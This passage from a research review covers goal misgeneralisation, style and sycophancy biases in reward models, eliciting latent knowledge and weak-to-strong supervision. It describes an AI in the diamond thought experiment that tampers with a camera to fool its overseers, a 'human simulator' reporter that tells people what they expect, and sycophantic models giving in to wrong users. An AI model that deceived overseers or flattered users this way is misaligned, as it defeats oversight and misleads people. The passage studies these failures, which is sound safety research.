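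The researchers could also redirect the mouse by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, at a chosen point in one cheese channel. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. In small mazes, a score for how readily the mouse took the path to a chosen square averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

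These experiments show that the network represented the cheese's location and used it. The channels could track cheese outside the region where it had appeared in training, so a failure to detect cheese in unfamiliar places probably doesn't explain most of the trips to the corner. The evidence that an agent can draw a distinction without consistently respecting it is therefore stronger here than in CoinRun.

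The edits changed where the network located the cheese but not how strongly it preferred cheese to the corner, so they did not correct the learned objective. The mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. The researchers also tried to change the strength of the cheese signal, which they measured as the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Redirecting an agent by editing its perception does not show that it has a single stored goal that engineers could replace. In the bird classifiers, by contrast, refitting the last layer changed how much each feature counted.

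### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues describe a case where this failure arose unintentionally. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a 3D landscape, in an order that changed between episodes. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could observe its past rewards. During training, a bot that visited the spheres in the right order sometimes accompanied the agent, which could learn the order quickly by following it.

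The researchers then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, collected one penalty after another and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. In a different test, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck. This failure of skill hurt its score much less than skilfully following the wrong bot did.

The reward had been correct throughout. The agent's input included the penalties, so it also had the information it needed to notice that it was following a bad guide. But its guide had always been right in training, so the agent could succeed without learning to check. It is less clear whether the network represented the difference between a good guide and a bad one, because it may not have processed that information into a usable form.

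The example shows that a correct reward is not enough. It does not show how common the problem is, and neither do most of the other known cases. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to go wrong.

### Whether "misgeneralization" is the right word

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares objected that the term suggests a system had the intended concept in training and then extended it incorrectly to new cases. He argued that the system may never have had the concept. Primates that grew clever enough to invent condoms, for example, were not misapplying an idea of genetic fitness, because they had never been pursuing it. One commenter added that the term implies there is a natural, correct way to generalise. Ambiguous training data do not provide one, and nothing in the CoinRun training levels showed that the goal was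 the coin rather than the end of the level.

Steven Byrnes, another researcher, defended the term in the comments. He takes "generalization" to cover whatever a trained system does in new situations, and "mis" to mean only that its programmer intended something else. People say that software "did the wrong thing" in the same sense. Another reply pointed out that "seeking the coin" and "seeking the right-hand side" describe the CoinRun agent equally well during training. Moving the coin shows that the first description was wrong, whatever is happening inside the network.

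These replies work for CoinRun, where the reward code awards 10 points for the coin wherever it is. The designers therefore specified a correct answer, even though the training levels never revealed it. The objection is stronger for the red line and the yellow gem, where the original reward does not determine which object should count.

Soares was more concerned that people who think of these failures as poor generalisation may expect them to go away once AI becomes smarter. He answered, much as Yudkowsky had answered Hibbard, that a very capable AI would probably understand what people mean by "happiness" but would not necessarily pursue it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how better understanding could even do harm. If an agent plans using a model of how the world works and a learned reward that is systematically biased, improving its model of the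 world would make the agent better at achieving the wrong goal.

### Measuring reward and representation separately

In most games, researchers have to guess which internal information an agent needs. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses tasks simple enough that this is known. Each task is an automaton, a small abstract machine with a few states. At each step, a symbol moves the machine to its next state. The agent chooses the symbol on about half the steps, and the other symbols are random. The agent sees the symbols but never the state, and it earns a reward only if the machine finishes in one of the accepting states. In one task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and the agent has to make the final count even.

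Because the rules are known, Allchin could calculate the best achievable reward and use a probe to test whether the agent's network represented the true state. Probe accuracy was sometimes high when reward was low, and the reverse also happened. In a task where the symbols had to end in 1000, for example, the probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common state, yet the agent earned only 41% of the best achievable reward.

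In a similar task, Allchin edited the activations that encoded the state and checked whether the agent's next choice changed as the machine's rules predicted. In three of the five trained agents, the predicted change occurred more often than it did after a random edit, in up to 47% of cases. In the other two it did not, so the probe could read a state that those agents apparently did not use to choose.

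The opposite case, in which an agent earned high reward without encoding the state, was rare. Allchin trained agents on 153 randomly generated machines. On 106 of them, the probe recovered less than half of the available information about the state, beyond what guessing would give. The agents earned at least 85% of the best achievable reward on only 2 of those 106. Limited capacity does not explain the poor recovery, because the same type of network could learn the states when trained on them directly.

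Agents failed to represent the state more often in machines where no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state, so that the agent has to keep track of the whole sequence. They failed in 86 of 103 such machines, compared with 20 of the other 50.

The end of a CoinRun level is a rival goal, whereas the hidden state is something an agent normally needs to track to earn the reward. This may be why agents so rarely earned high reward without tracking it. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often agents adopt the wrong goal, but it does show that researchers cannot infer what an agent represents from its score, or its score from what it represents.

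### Agents that already have the concepts

A CoinRun agent learns about coins only from the game, which gives it no reason to develop a concept of a coin separate from the end of the level, so it may never do so. A large pretrained model already has both concepts, and its user can tell it in words which one matters. The rate at which small agents miss the coin is therefore weak evidence of how often such a model would make the same mistake. Training can still be ambiguous between two goals, though, and the model's prior knowledge might favour either.

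An early example is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues gave it ten sample conversations in which the model asked a user for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. Its arithmetic suggests that it could tell a number from an unknown. The samples were equally consistent with asking only for missing values and with always asking at least one question, and Gopher always asked at least one. Gopher is several generations old, and the test involved no further training, so it is weak evidence about how current models would behave as trained agents.

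In a preliminary experiment, Allchin tried the hidden-state tasks on Qwen2.5, a more recent family of language models. In one task with seven states, a probe identified the state inside the 3-billion-parameter model with 87% accuracy before any training on the task, compared with about 14% by guessing. But the model earned only 21% of the best achievable reward, hardly more than random play. During reinforcement learning, five of six runs reached roughly the best achievable reward, but all five later fell back. In one run whose reward had dropped to 6% of the best achievable, the probe could still identify the state with 78% accuracy. Pretraining had already supplied the information, but how well the model used it changed during training.

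A model can also learn the proxy during pretraining. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in simple grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But objects that resembled goals also systematically influenced its behaviour when they were useless. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions in the prompt did not always override this association. The model may therefore have started with a tendency similar to that of the mouse in the keys-and-chests game, which learned to overvalue keys from mazes where they were scarce.

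## Quality and style in reward models

A few lines of game code awarded points to the agents in CoinRun. Nobody can write such code to score "a good answer", so developers of AI assistants often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores in place of points. They want the scores to depend on the quality of an answer, but length, layout and a confident tone are possible proxy features because they may correlate with quality in the training data.

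### From preferences to scores

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, in which the network reads a prompt followed by an answer, and a single linear layer turns the activations at the last token into one number, the score. The last layer of the bird classifiers worked the same way, so a reward model's activations could also carry information about quality that the linear layer gives too little weight.

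The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores *r*(A) and *r*(B) into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

Training lowers the average of −ln P(preferred answer beats the other). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 0.73 probability of beating B. The loss is then 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

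The finished reward model then provides the training signal for another model, the assistant. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) studies methods in which the assistant writes several answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. Training makes an answer more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if below. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 6 have an average of 3, so the training signals are −2, −1 and +3. A penalty keeps the assistant from moving too far from its starting point.

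Suppose the reward model adds half a point to any answer formatted as a list. Lists then tend to score above average, so the assistant learns to write more and more of them, whether or not they help the reader.

### What reward models prefer

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) tested five features of style: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 queries to exaggerate that feature and leave the rest alone. Because rewriting can change a text in other ways, they had the model rewrite each exaggerated answer to undo the exaggeration, and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people also judged each pair.

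The reward models favoured the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. The preference for structure is less worrying than the preference for length, because people liked structure about as much as the models did, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Across all five features, the disagreement rate was 39.4%.

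The four reward models in the study favoured sycophantic answers no more than people did. Three general-purpose language models prompted to pick the better answer favoured the sycophantic one in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

Those comparisons depend on whose taste counts as correct. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. They tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, a ranking of how often reward models pick the better answer. For each model they kept only the questions on which it gave the right answer the highest score. Then they added a suggestion from the user to the prompt and recorded how often the model favoured the suggested answer:

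| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

This measures ability and use in the same model. Every model had picked the right answer unaided on every question in its set, yet a wrong suggestion still changed the outcome between 24% and 63% of the time. The DeBERTa figures need some caution because that model dropped the right answer in about 40% of cases even when the user endorsed it, so it had probably guessed some of its unaided answers correctly by luck.

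Size seems to have helped. The two Skywork-Qwen models were trained with the same pipeline, and the one with 8 billion parameters favoured wrong suggestions far less often than the one with 0.6 billion. But the gap between the two Llama models is wider, even though they are the same size, so differences in training can matter at least as much as size.

Fein and colleagues also found that the reward models gave hedged answers lower scores. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one.

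Their results on length show that correcting a bias can easily go too far. They compared a wrong solution to a school maths problem with two correct ones, of about 170 and 480 words. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions were of ordinary length, but it often chose the correct solution when that solution was long. Several newer models could instead prefer a short wrong solution to a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently replaced it with a preference for short ones.

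### What reward models represent

Huo and colleagues built a benchmark, MRMBench, to find out what reward models encode. They froze each model and trained a linear probe on the activations that feed its score, using 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers for each of six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. One of the best performers, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6% accuracy on the binary version of the tasks, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on the same language model. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 90.9% on harmlessness, 72.6% on correctness and 71.1% on helpfulness, where always guessing the more common label would score roughly 58%.

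Some of the other figures may be uninformative. Five models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and three scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity, as we would expect if the probes always gave the most common label. A control with random labels, like the one described at the start, would help show whether they did.

Huo and colleagues found that reward models with higher probe accuracy tended to produce better assistants. They trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs and used each to train the same language model. For every property, the correlation between probe accuracy and the trained assistant's win rate was above 0.8. This is some evidence that a model's ability to draw a distinction predicts whether its learned objective respects it. However, the reward models were trained on different amounts of preference data, and more data could have improved the representation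 and the scoring rule separately.

MRMBench does not test whether the same models' scores follow correctness when style favors the wrong answer, so it can only be compared indirectly with the biases above. The closest comparison uses QRM-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model also tested in *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Huo and colleagues' probe predicted correctness from the model's activations with 70.3% accuracy. Sun and colleagues tested the model's scores on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better. The scores favored the better answer 73.4% of the time when both answers had the same formatting, but only 47.5% of the time when the worse answer had the fancier formatting. The two studies used different texts.

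RM-Bench by itself gives a more direct comparison, much like testing a bird classifier on grey backgrounds and then on misleading ones. On its Easy pairs the better answer has the fancier formatting, on Normal pairs the formatting is equal, and on Hard pairs the worse answer has the fancier formatting. Sun and colleagues report these accuracies for six reward models, all built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
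|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| QRM | 87.8% | 73.4% | 47.5% |
| URM | 83.9% | 73.7% | 53.7% |
| Base-RM | 85.5% | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| Ins-RM | 90.7% | 75.8% | 43.8% |
| Tulu | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |

The six models were almost equally good at judging content when formatting could not help or mislead them, with Normal accuracies between 73% and 76%. Their Hard accuracies ranged from 34% to 54%, and the best model on Normal pairs was the second worst on Hard ones. Six models whose Normal accuracies span only 2.5 points cannot establish a trend, but among these models, the ability to judge content evidently did not determine how much formatting could sway their judgments.

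Li and colleagues approached the gap between representation and score from another direction. They give examples in which a reward model assigned two answers nearly the same score, or ranked them the wrong way round, although its activations clearly separated them. They do not report how often this happens. They then adjusted the scores within each group of answers so that answers with similar activations received similar scores. The adjusted scores *x* minimise

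Σ (*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)² + λ Σ *K*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)²,

where *r*ᵢ is the original score of answer *i*, *K*ᵢⱼ is larger the closer two answers' activations are, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. An assistant that learned from the adjusted scores won 57.8% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, up from 51.5% with the original scores. Shuffling the activations between answers made the results worse than no adjustment, and pulling all scores towards the group's average made little difference. The activations therefore held useful information about preferences that the score alone did not pass on. The gain may come from averaging out noise, though, and need not reflect any correction of a bias towards style.

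Reward models do not always rely on style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether they can pick the answer that suits a particular user. Classifiers that saw only stylistic features were at most 65% accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also reports that reward models' preferences survived paraphrasing. But because style gives little indication of which answer is right, the benchmark resembles the Normal pairs more than the Hard ones. Like the Normal accuracies, its results show that reward models can judge content.

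### Changing how much style counts

Developers can try to correct a scoring rule with disambiguating examples. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, exaggerated the feature in the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, while average accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the leaderboard's test, stayed about the same. But disagreement rose by 4.7 points for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy. The models had not originally overvalued those two features, so training against them pushed the scores too far the other way.

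Such training supplies new evidence about what people want, whereas Sun and colleagues' method, SteerRM, changes a reward model's scores without retraining. They used GPT-4.1 mini to write 500 answers in two versions, one with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists) and one in plain text with the same words. Then they applied a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, set them to zero and computed the reward model's score from the result.

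Averaged over the six models, accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 7.3 points, from 46.2% to 53.5%. It fell by 5.1 points on Easy pairs, where formatting had favored the right answer, and by 1.0 point on Normal pairs. Like refitting a last layer, the edit cannot add information about which answer is better, so the improvement on Hard pairs must come from reweighting information the model already had. The repair was partial, narrowing the gap between Normal and Hard accuracy from 28 points to about 20. The method also worked on a model built on Gemma, and on a test in which the researchers made the wrong answers more polite.

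In a cruder edit, Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations. The Skywork model's accuracy rose to 81.5% on Hard pairs but fell to 20.8% on Easy pairs and 54.0% on Normal pairs. The edit mostly reversed the model's preference for formatting and also damaged its judgement of content, which shows how entangled style and content can be.

The formatting features were similar across the Llama models, but the models relied on these proxies to different degrees. Zeroing the features that mattered in Skywork raised the Tulu model's accuracy by 28.4 points on Hard pairs and lowered it by 10.4 on Normal pairs. The same edit in URM raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered Normal accuracy by 1.1.

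Fein and colleagues removed single directions from the activations just before the score. This reduced the biases involving length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2, initially 70.1%, stayed at or above 69.3%. The hedging result is the most informative because, after the edit, every model tended to score the direct wording higher on questions it had ranked correctly and the hedged wording higher on questions it had ranked incorrectly. The models had therefore carried some information about their own reliability, which a general bias against hedging had hidden.

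The same treatment failed for sycophancy. Removing a direction for agreement with the user could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

Fel and colleagues had more success by intervening during training. They worked with direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In effect, the assistant serves as its own. The score of an answer *y* is

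*r*(*y*) = β ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)),

where π(*y*) is the probability that the assistant gives to the answer, π₀(*y*) is the probability it gave before this training began, and β is a constant. The preference margin is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's.

They started from a problem with the language model OLMo-3-7B that Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. After the model correctly answered each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the user insisted that it was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards, although no training pair openly showed an assistant giving in to a user who was wrong.

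Fel and colleagues found a direction for this kind of agreement in the model's activations and penalized how much the preference margin depended on that direction, as they had done with backgrounds in the bird classifiers. They did not change the preference pairs. The best version of the penalty prevented nearly all of the increase in sycophancy that DPO otherwise caused. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks was close to that of the model trained without the penalty. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

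Alternatives did worse. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly, and lowering the learning rate removed the benefits of DPO along with the sycophancy. Some other forms of the penalty also failed here, although they had worked well on the birds.

After the training, the network still represented agreement. The original direction detected it with an AUROC of 0.931, down from 0.981, and a newly trained linear probe detected it perfectly. The training therefore reduced the model's use of the distinction but left its ability to draw it intact. This result is compatible with the failure that Fein and colleagues report, because the two methods and measurements differ. Fein and colleagues edited finished reward models and measured agreement with a suggestion in the question, whereas the penalty was applied during training, so the rest of the network could adapt.

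### Whether the labels are at fault

A reward model is trained to predict people's choices. If annotators like lists and flattery, a model that rewards them has learned correctly from its data, and the remedy would be better data. The findings on structure fit this explanation well. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training pairs and found that when only one answer was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Their own judges' preference for structure was about as strong as the reward models'.

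Jargon is a harder case. Annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Suppose nothing else separated the two answers. The Bradley–Terry loss would then be lowest if jargon added

ln(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18

to the score. A model that learned this perfectly would score the jargon higher in every matched pair, and so would disagree with people in the 45.6% of pairs where they chose the plain answer. A weak tendency in the labels becomes a uniform ranking. Bharadwaj and colleagues' measures count only which answer scored higher, so much of the disagreement they found could come from models that had fitted their labels well.

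That arithmetic falls slightly short of the observed disagreement of more than 50%. The people who judged the matched pairs also liked jargon less than the training labels would suggest. One possible reason is that technical terms in ordinary answers often come with real expertise, while the rewriting added only the terms. If so, the training annotators were right to choose answers with technical terms, and the problem was that the training data seldom separated jargon from expertise. Adding pairs that did separate them reduced the disagreement.

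For the half of the data that contributed most to OLMo's sycophancy, developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write every preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, write every rejected one, assuming that the large model's answers would be better. Nobody judged these pairs, so annotators' taste cannot explain the sycophancy that came from them. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a user who was wrong. Blank and colleagues point out that the score that best explains such labels measures how much more likely the large model was than the small one to write an answer, which reflects its sycophancy as well as its skill. When they swapped the labels, the trained model gave in 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% for the original labels on the same pairs.

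In that sense the model had learned its data correctly. But sycophancy was not necessary to fit the data, since Fel and colleagues' penalised model fitted the same pairs almost as well without it. As in the worked example with two features, several rules fitted the data about equally well. Ordinary training produced one of them, and a small extra constraint was enough to produce another.

Some reward models picked the right answer unaided but then favoured a user's wrong one, and the reason is less clear. Annotators may have approved of users' errors, in which case the models learned the mistake from their training labels. Or annotators may have liked agreement only where it did no harm, and the models generalised that preference to questions of fact. Fein and colleagues did not examine the training labels, so their results fit either account.

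## The truth and what the supervisor believes

A model that learns from people's judgements might learn to track the truth or what people believe, and the two agree wherever people are right. People can't supply an example that distinguishes them on questions whose answers nobody can check. A bias towards length or formatting is easier to correct, because someone can write a short, plain answer that is better than a long, formatted one and label it as better.

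In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this ambiguity into a research problem and explained it with a story about a diamond.

### A diamond and a camera

An AI protects a diamond in a vault that has too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate. Part of the AI takes in what a camera shows and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a good-looking video. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video looks just as good.

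The predictor must contain some information about the tampering, because it can predict what the camera will show after someone has interfered with it. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train the reporter on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in situations they cannot understand.

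Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" answers by translating the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. If the AI hides a theft so well that no viewer could notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin to find out which goal their agents had learned, but here the cases that distinguish the two reporters are exactly those in which people do not know the right answer.

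Greater ability does not determine which reporter training will produce. A better predictor has more accurate information about the diamond, which the direct translator needs, but it may also have learned more about people, which the human simulator needs. The result may depend on which reporter is easier to learn from the predictor's representation, as it did with grammar and surface cues. The direct translator could be harder to learn. In one of the report's examples, the predictor stores what occupies each point in space, and the translator has to search those points to find out whether the diamond is in the vault. Translation could get harder as ability grows if more capable predictors represent the world less like people do.

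Mistakes in the labels make matters worse. Suppose people mislabel 2% of the training questions in a predictable way. A perfect human simulator predicts every label, so its loss is close to zero. A direct translator that cannot foresee the mistakes does best by giving each true answer a probability of 0.98, for an average loss of

−0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ 0.10.

Each mistake is a disambiguating example that favours the wrong rule.

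Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they found one plausible way it could fail. They do not argue that training will probably produce the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, describes one idea that uses pairs of situations with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by letting its answers vary with some irrelevant hidden detail.

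### Learning from a weaker model

Whether real models learn the truth from flawed labels is a question for experiments. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples, which it does with some errors.
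2. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those flawed labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best it could do.

They scored the student by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the result of the third step. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones.

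In one of their smaller experiments, on images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. A student with a ceiling of 63.7% reached 60.7%, so its PGR was 4.1/7.1, or 0.58. A more capable student with a ceiling of 74.9% reached 64.2%, for a PGR of 7.6/18.3, or 0.42. The more capable student was more accurate, but it recovered a smaller share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling.

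The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which are several generations old. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering questions that need common sense, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Larger students recovered a larger share of the gap on language tasks but a smaller share in chess.

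Recovery was lowest in reward modelling, where the student had to learn which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. This is the most worrying of the three results, because developers use reward models to shape what an assistant pursues.

Burns and colleagues left the reason for the difference open, but one of their experiments suggests that the concept was not prominent enough in the student. They first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping the later training at the best moment brought PGR to 30–40%, but they needed correct labels to find that moment.

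On language tasks, changing the training loss helped more. The new loss included a term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they differed from the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helped less, or did harm, when the supervisor and student were close in size.

Some of these results support the view that more capable models learn better rules. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though training rewarded copying. Fine-tuning on flawed labels could also make the truth easier to read from a student's activations. On a set of language tasks, linear probes trained with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after it was fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's labels. After fine-tuning on correct labels,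 the probes averaged 82%. The bird classifiers had similarly contained good information about the bird while giving unreliable answers.

A student's improvement may come partly from what its supervisor taught it, and not only from concepts it already had. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a model with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from one with 70%, and answers that the two models know different things. If so, a student would improve less under a supervisor with little to teach it.

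### Errors that are easy to copy

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce students with different accuracies. Suppose both supervisors answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. One makes its mistakes at random, so 70% of its labels are right on every kind of question. The best prediction of its label is always the true answer, so a student that learns to make that prediction will be right every time. The other supervisor is always right on seven kinds of question out of ten and always wrong on the other three. The best prediction of its label is wrong on those three kinds, so a student that fits the labels perfectly scores 70%.

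Burns and colleagues found the same contrast with linear classifiers that learned to answer science questions from a language model's activations. When the supervisor used some of the same features as the student, the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly and was hardly more accurate. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to give the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

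They also made it trivial to copy the supervisor on the original language tasks, by ending each prompt with a sentence that gave the supervisor's opinion, correct or incorrect, and asked the student what it thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. The students were as capable as before and the labels had the same errors, but the supervisor's opinion had become the easiest feature to use.

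This result is the reason for the paper's most important caveat, which is that the finding that larger students copy fewer errors may not hold when the supervisor is human. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from text that people wrote. The students in these experiments had no such preparation for predicting a small language model's mistakes.

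Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical reason why a capable student might copy more errors. They study linear students that learn from unlimited data. Let *f* be the true answer and *f* + *e* the supervisor's label, so *e* is the supervisor's error. In the simplest case, the student fits whatever part of the label it can represent and ignores the rest. Its average squared error is then

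*A* + ‖*e*ᵣ‖²,

where *A* is the squared size of the part of the truth that the student cannot represent, and *e*ᵣ is the part of the supervisor's error that it can.

In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures fit a supervisor's error with parts of size 4 and 1, and a value of 2 for *A*. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6, worse than the supervisor's, if it can represent only the larger part.

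Greater ability affects both terms of the formula. A student that can represent more of the truth has a smaller *A*, but it may also represent more of the supervisor's error. A student that could represent everything would reproduce the labels exactly and have a PGR of zero.

Real students train briefly on limited data, so they need not reach that limit. But *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes that too much training makes a strong model overfit a weak one's labels. Burns and colleagues had seen this in reward modelling, where the accuracy of a student much larger than its supervisor often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through the data once.

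A supervisor's errors can also come from relying on a proxy, such as the background in pictures of birds. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors trained on data in which some groups were rare. When the student failed to improve on such a supervisor, retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident helped substantially. The method needs no group labels, but it relies on the student's confidence as a guide to the truth.

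### Right answers inside models trained to give wrong ones

Even if a model's answers follow the supervisor's beliefs, its activations may still reveal the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. A model would reject 23 + 45 = 78 for Alice and accept it for Bob.

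The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give. The probes' training data are therefore ambiguous in the same way as the reporter's. Bob's prompts separate the two answers. On these, probes on the middle layers usually continued to track the right answer, while those on later layers sometimes switched to the model's answer.

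The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, closer to the diamond problem, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. The best kind had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap, ranging from 40% for science questions to 92% for judging sentiment. Recovery was also higher for more capable models.

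These models represented the truth on Bob's prompts almost as well as on Alice's, but did not use it in their answers to Bob. Their training may have helped preserve this representation, because they still had to answer correctly whenever Alice's name appeared. Training only on a mistaken supervisor's answers would do less to encourage a model to represent the truth separately from the supervisor's beliefs.

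In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a secret word from a model they had trained to hint at the word without saying it. The word never appeared in the model's training data or prompt. Methods that looked inside the model recovered the word, and so did methods that used only its outputs. A researcher can easily check a guess at a single word, but not a report of an undetectable theft.

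### How prominent the truth is

If a model already has a clear concept of truth, perhaps it can be trained without a supervisor's flawed labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had pretrained models label their own training data. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. It then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

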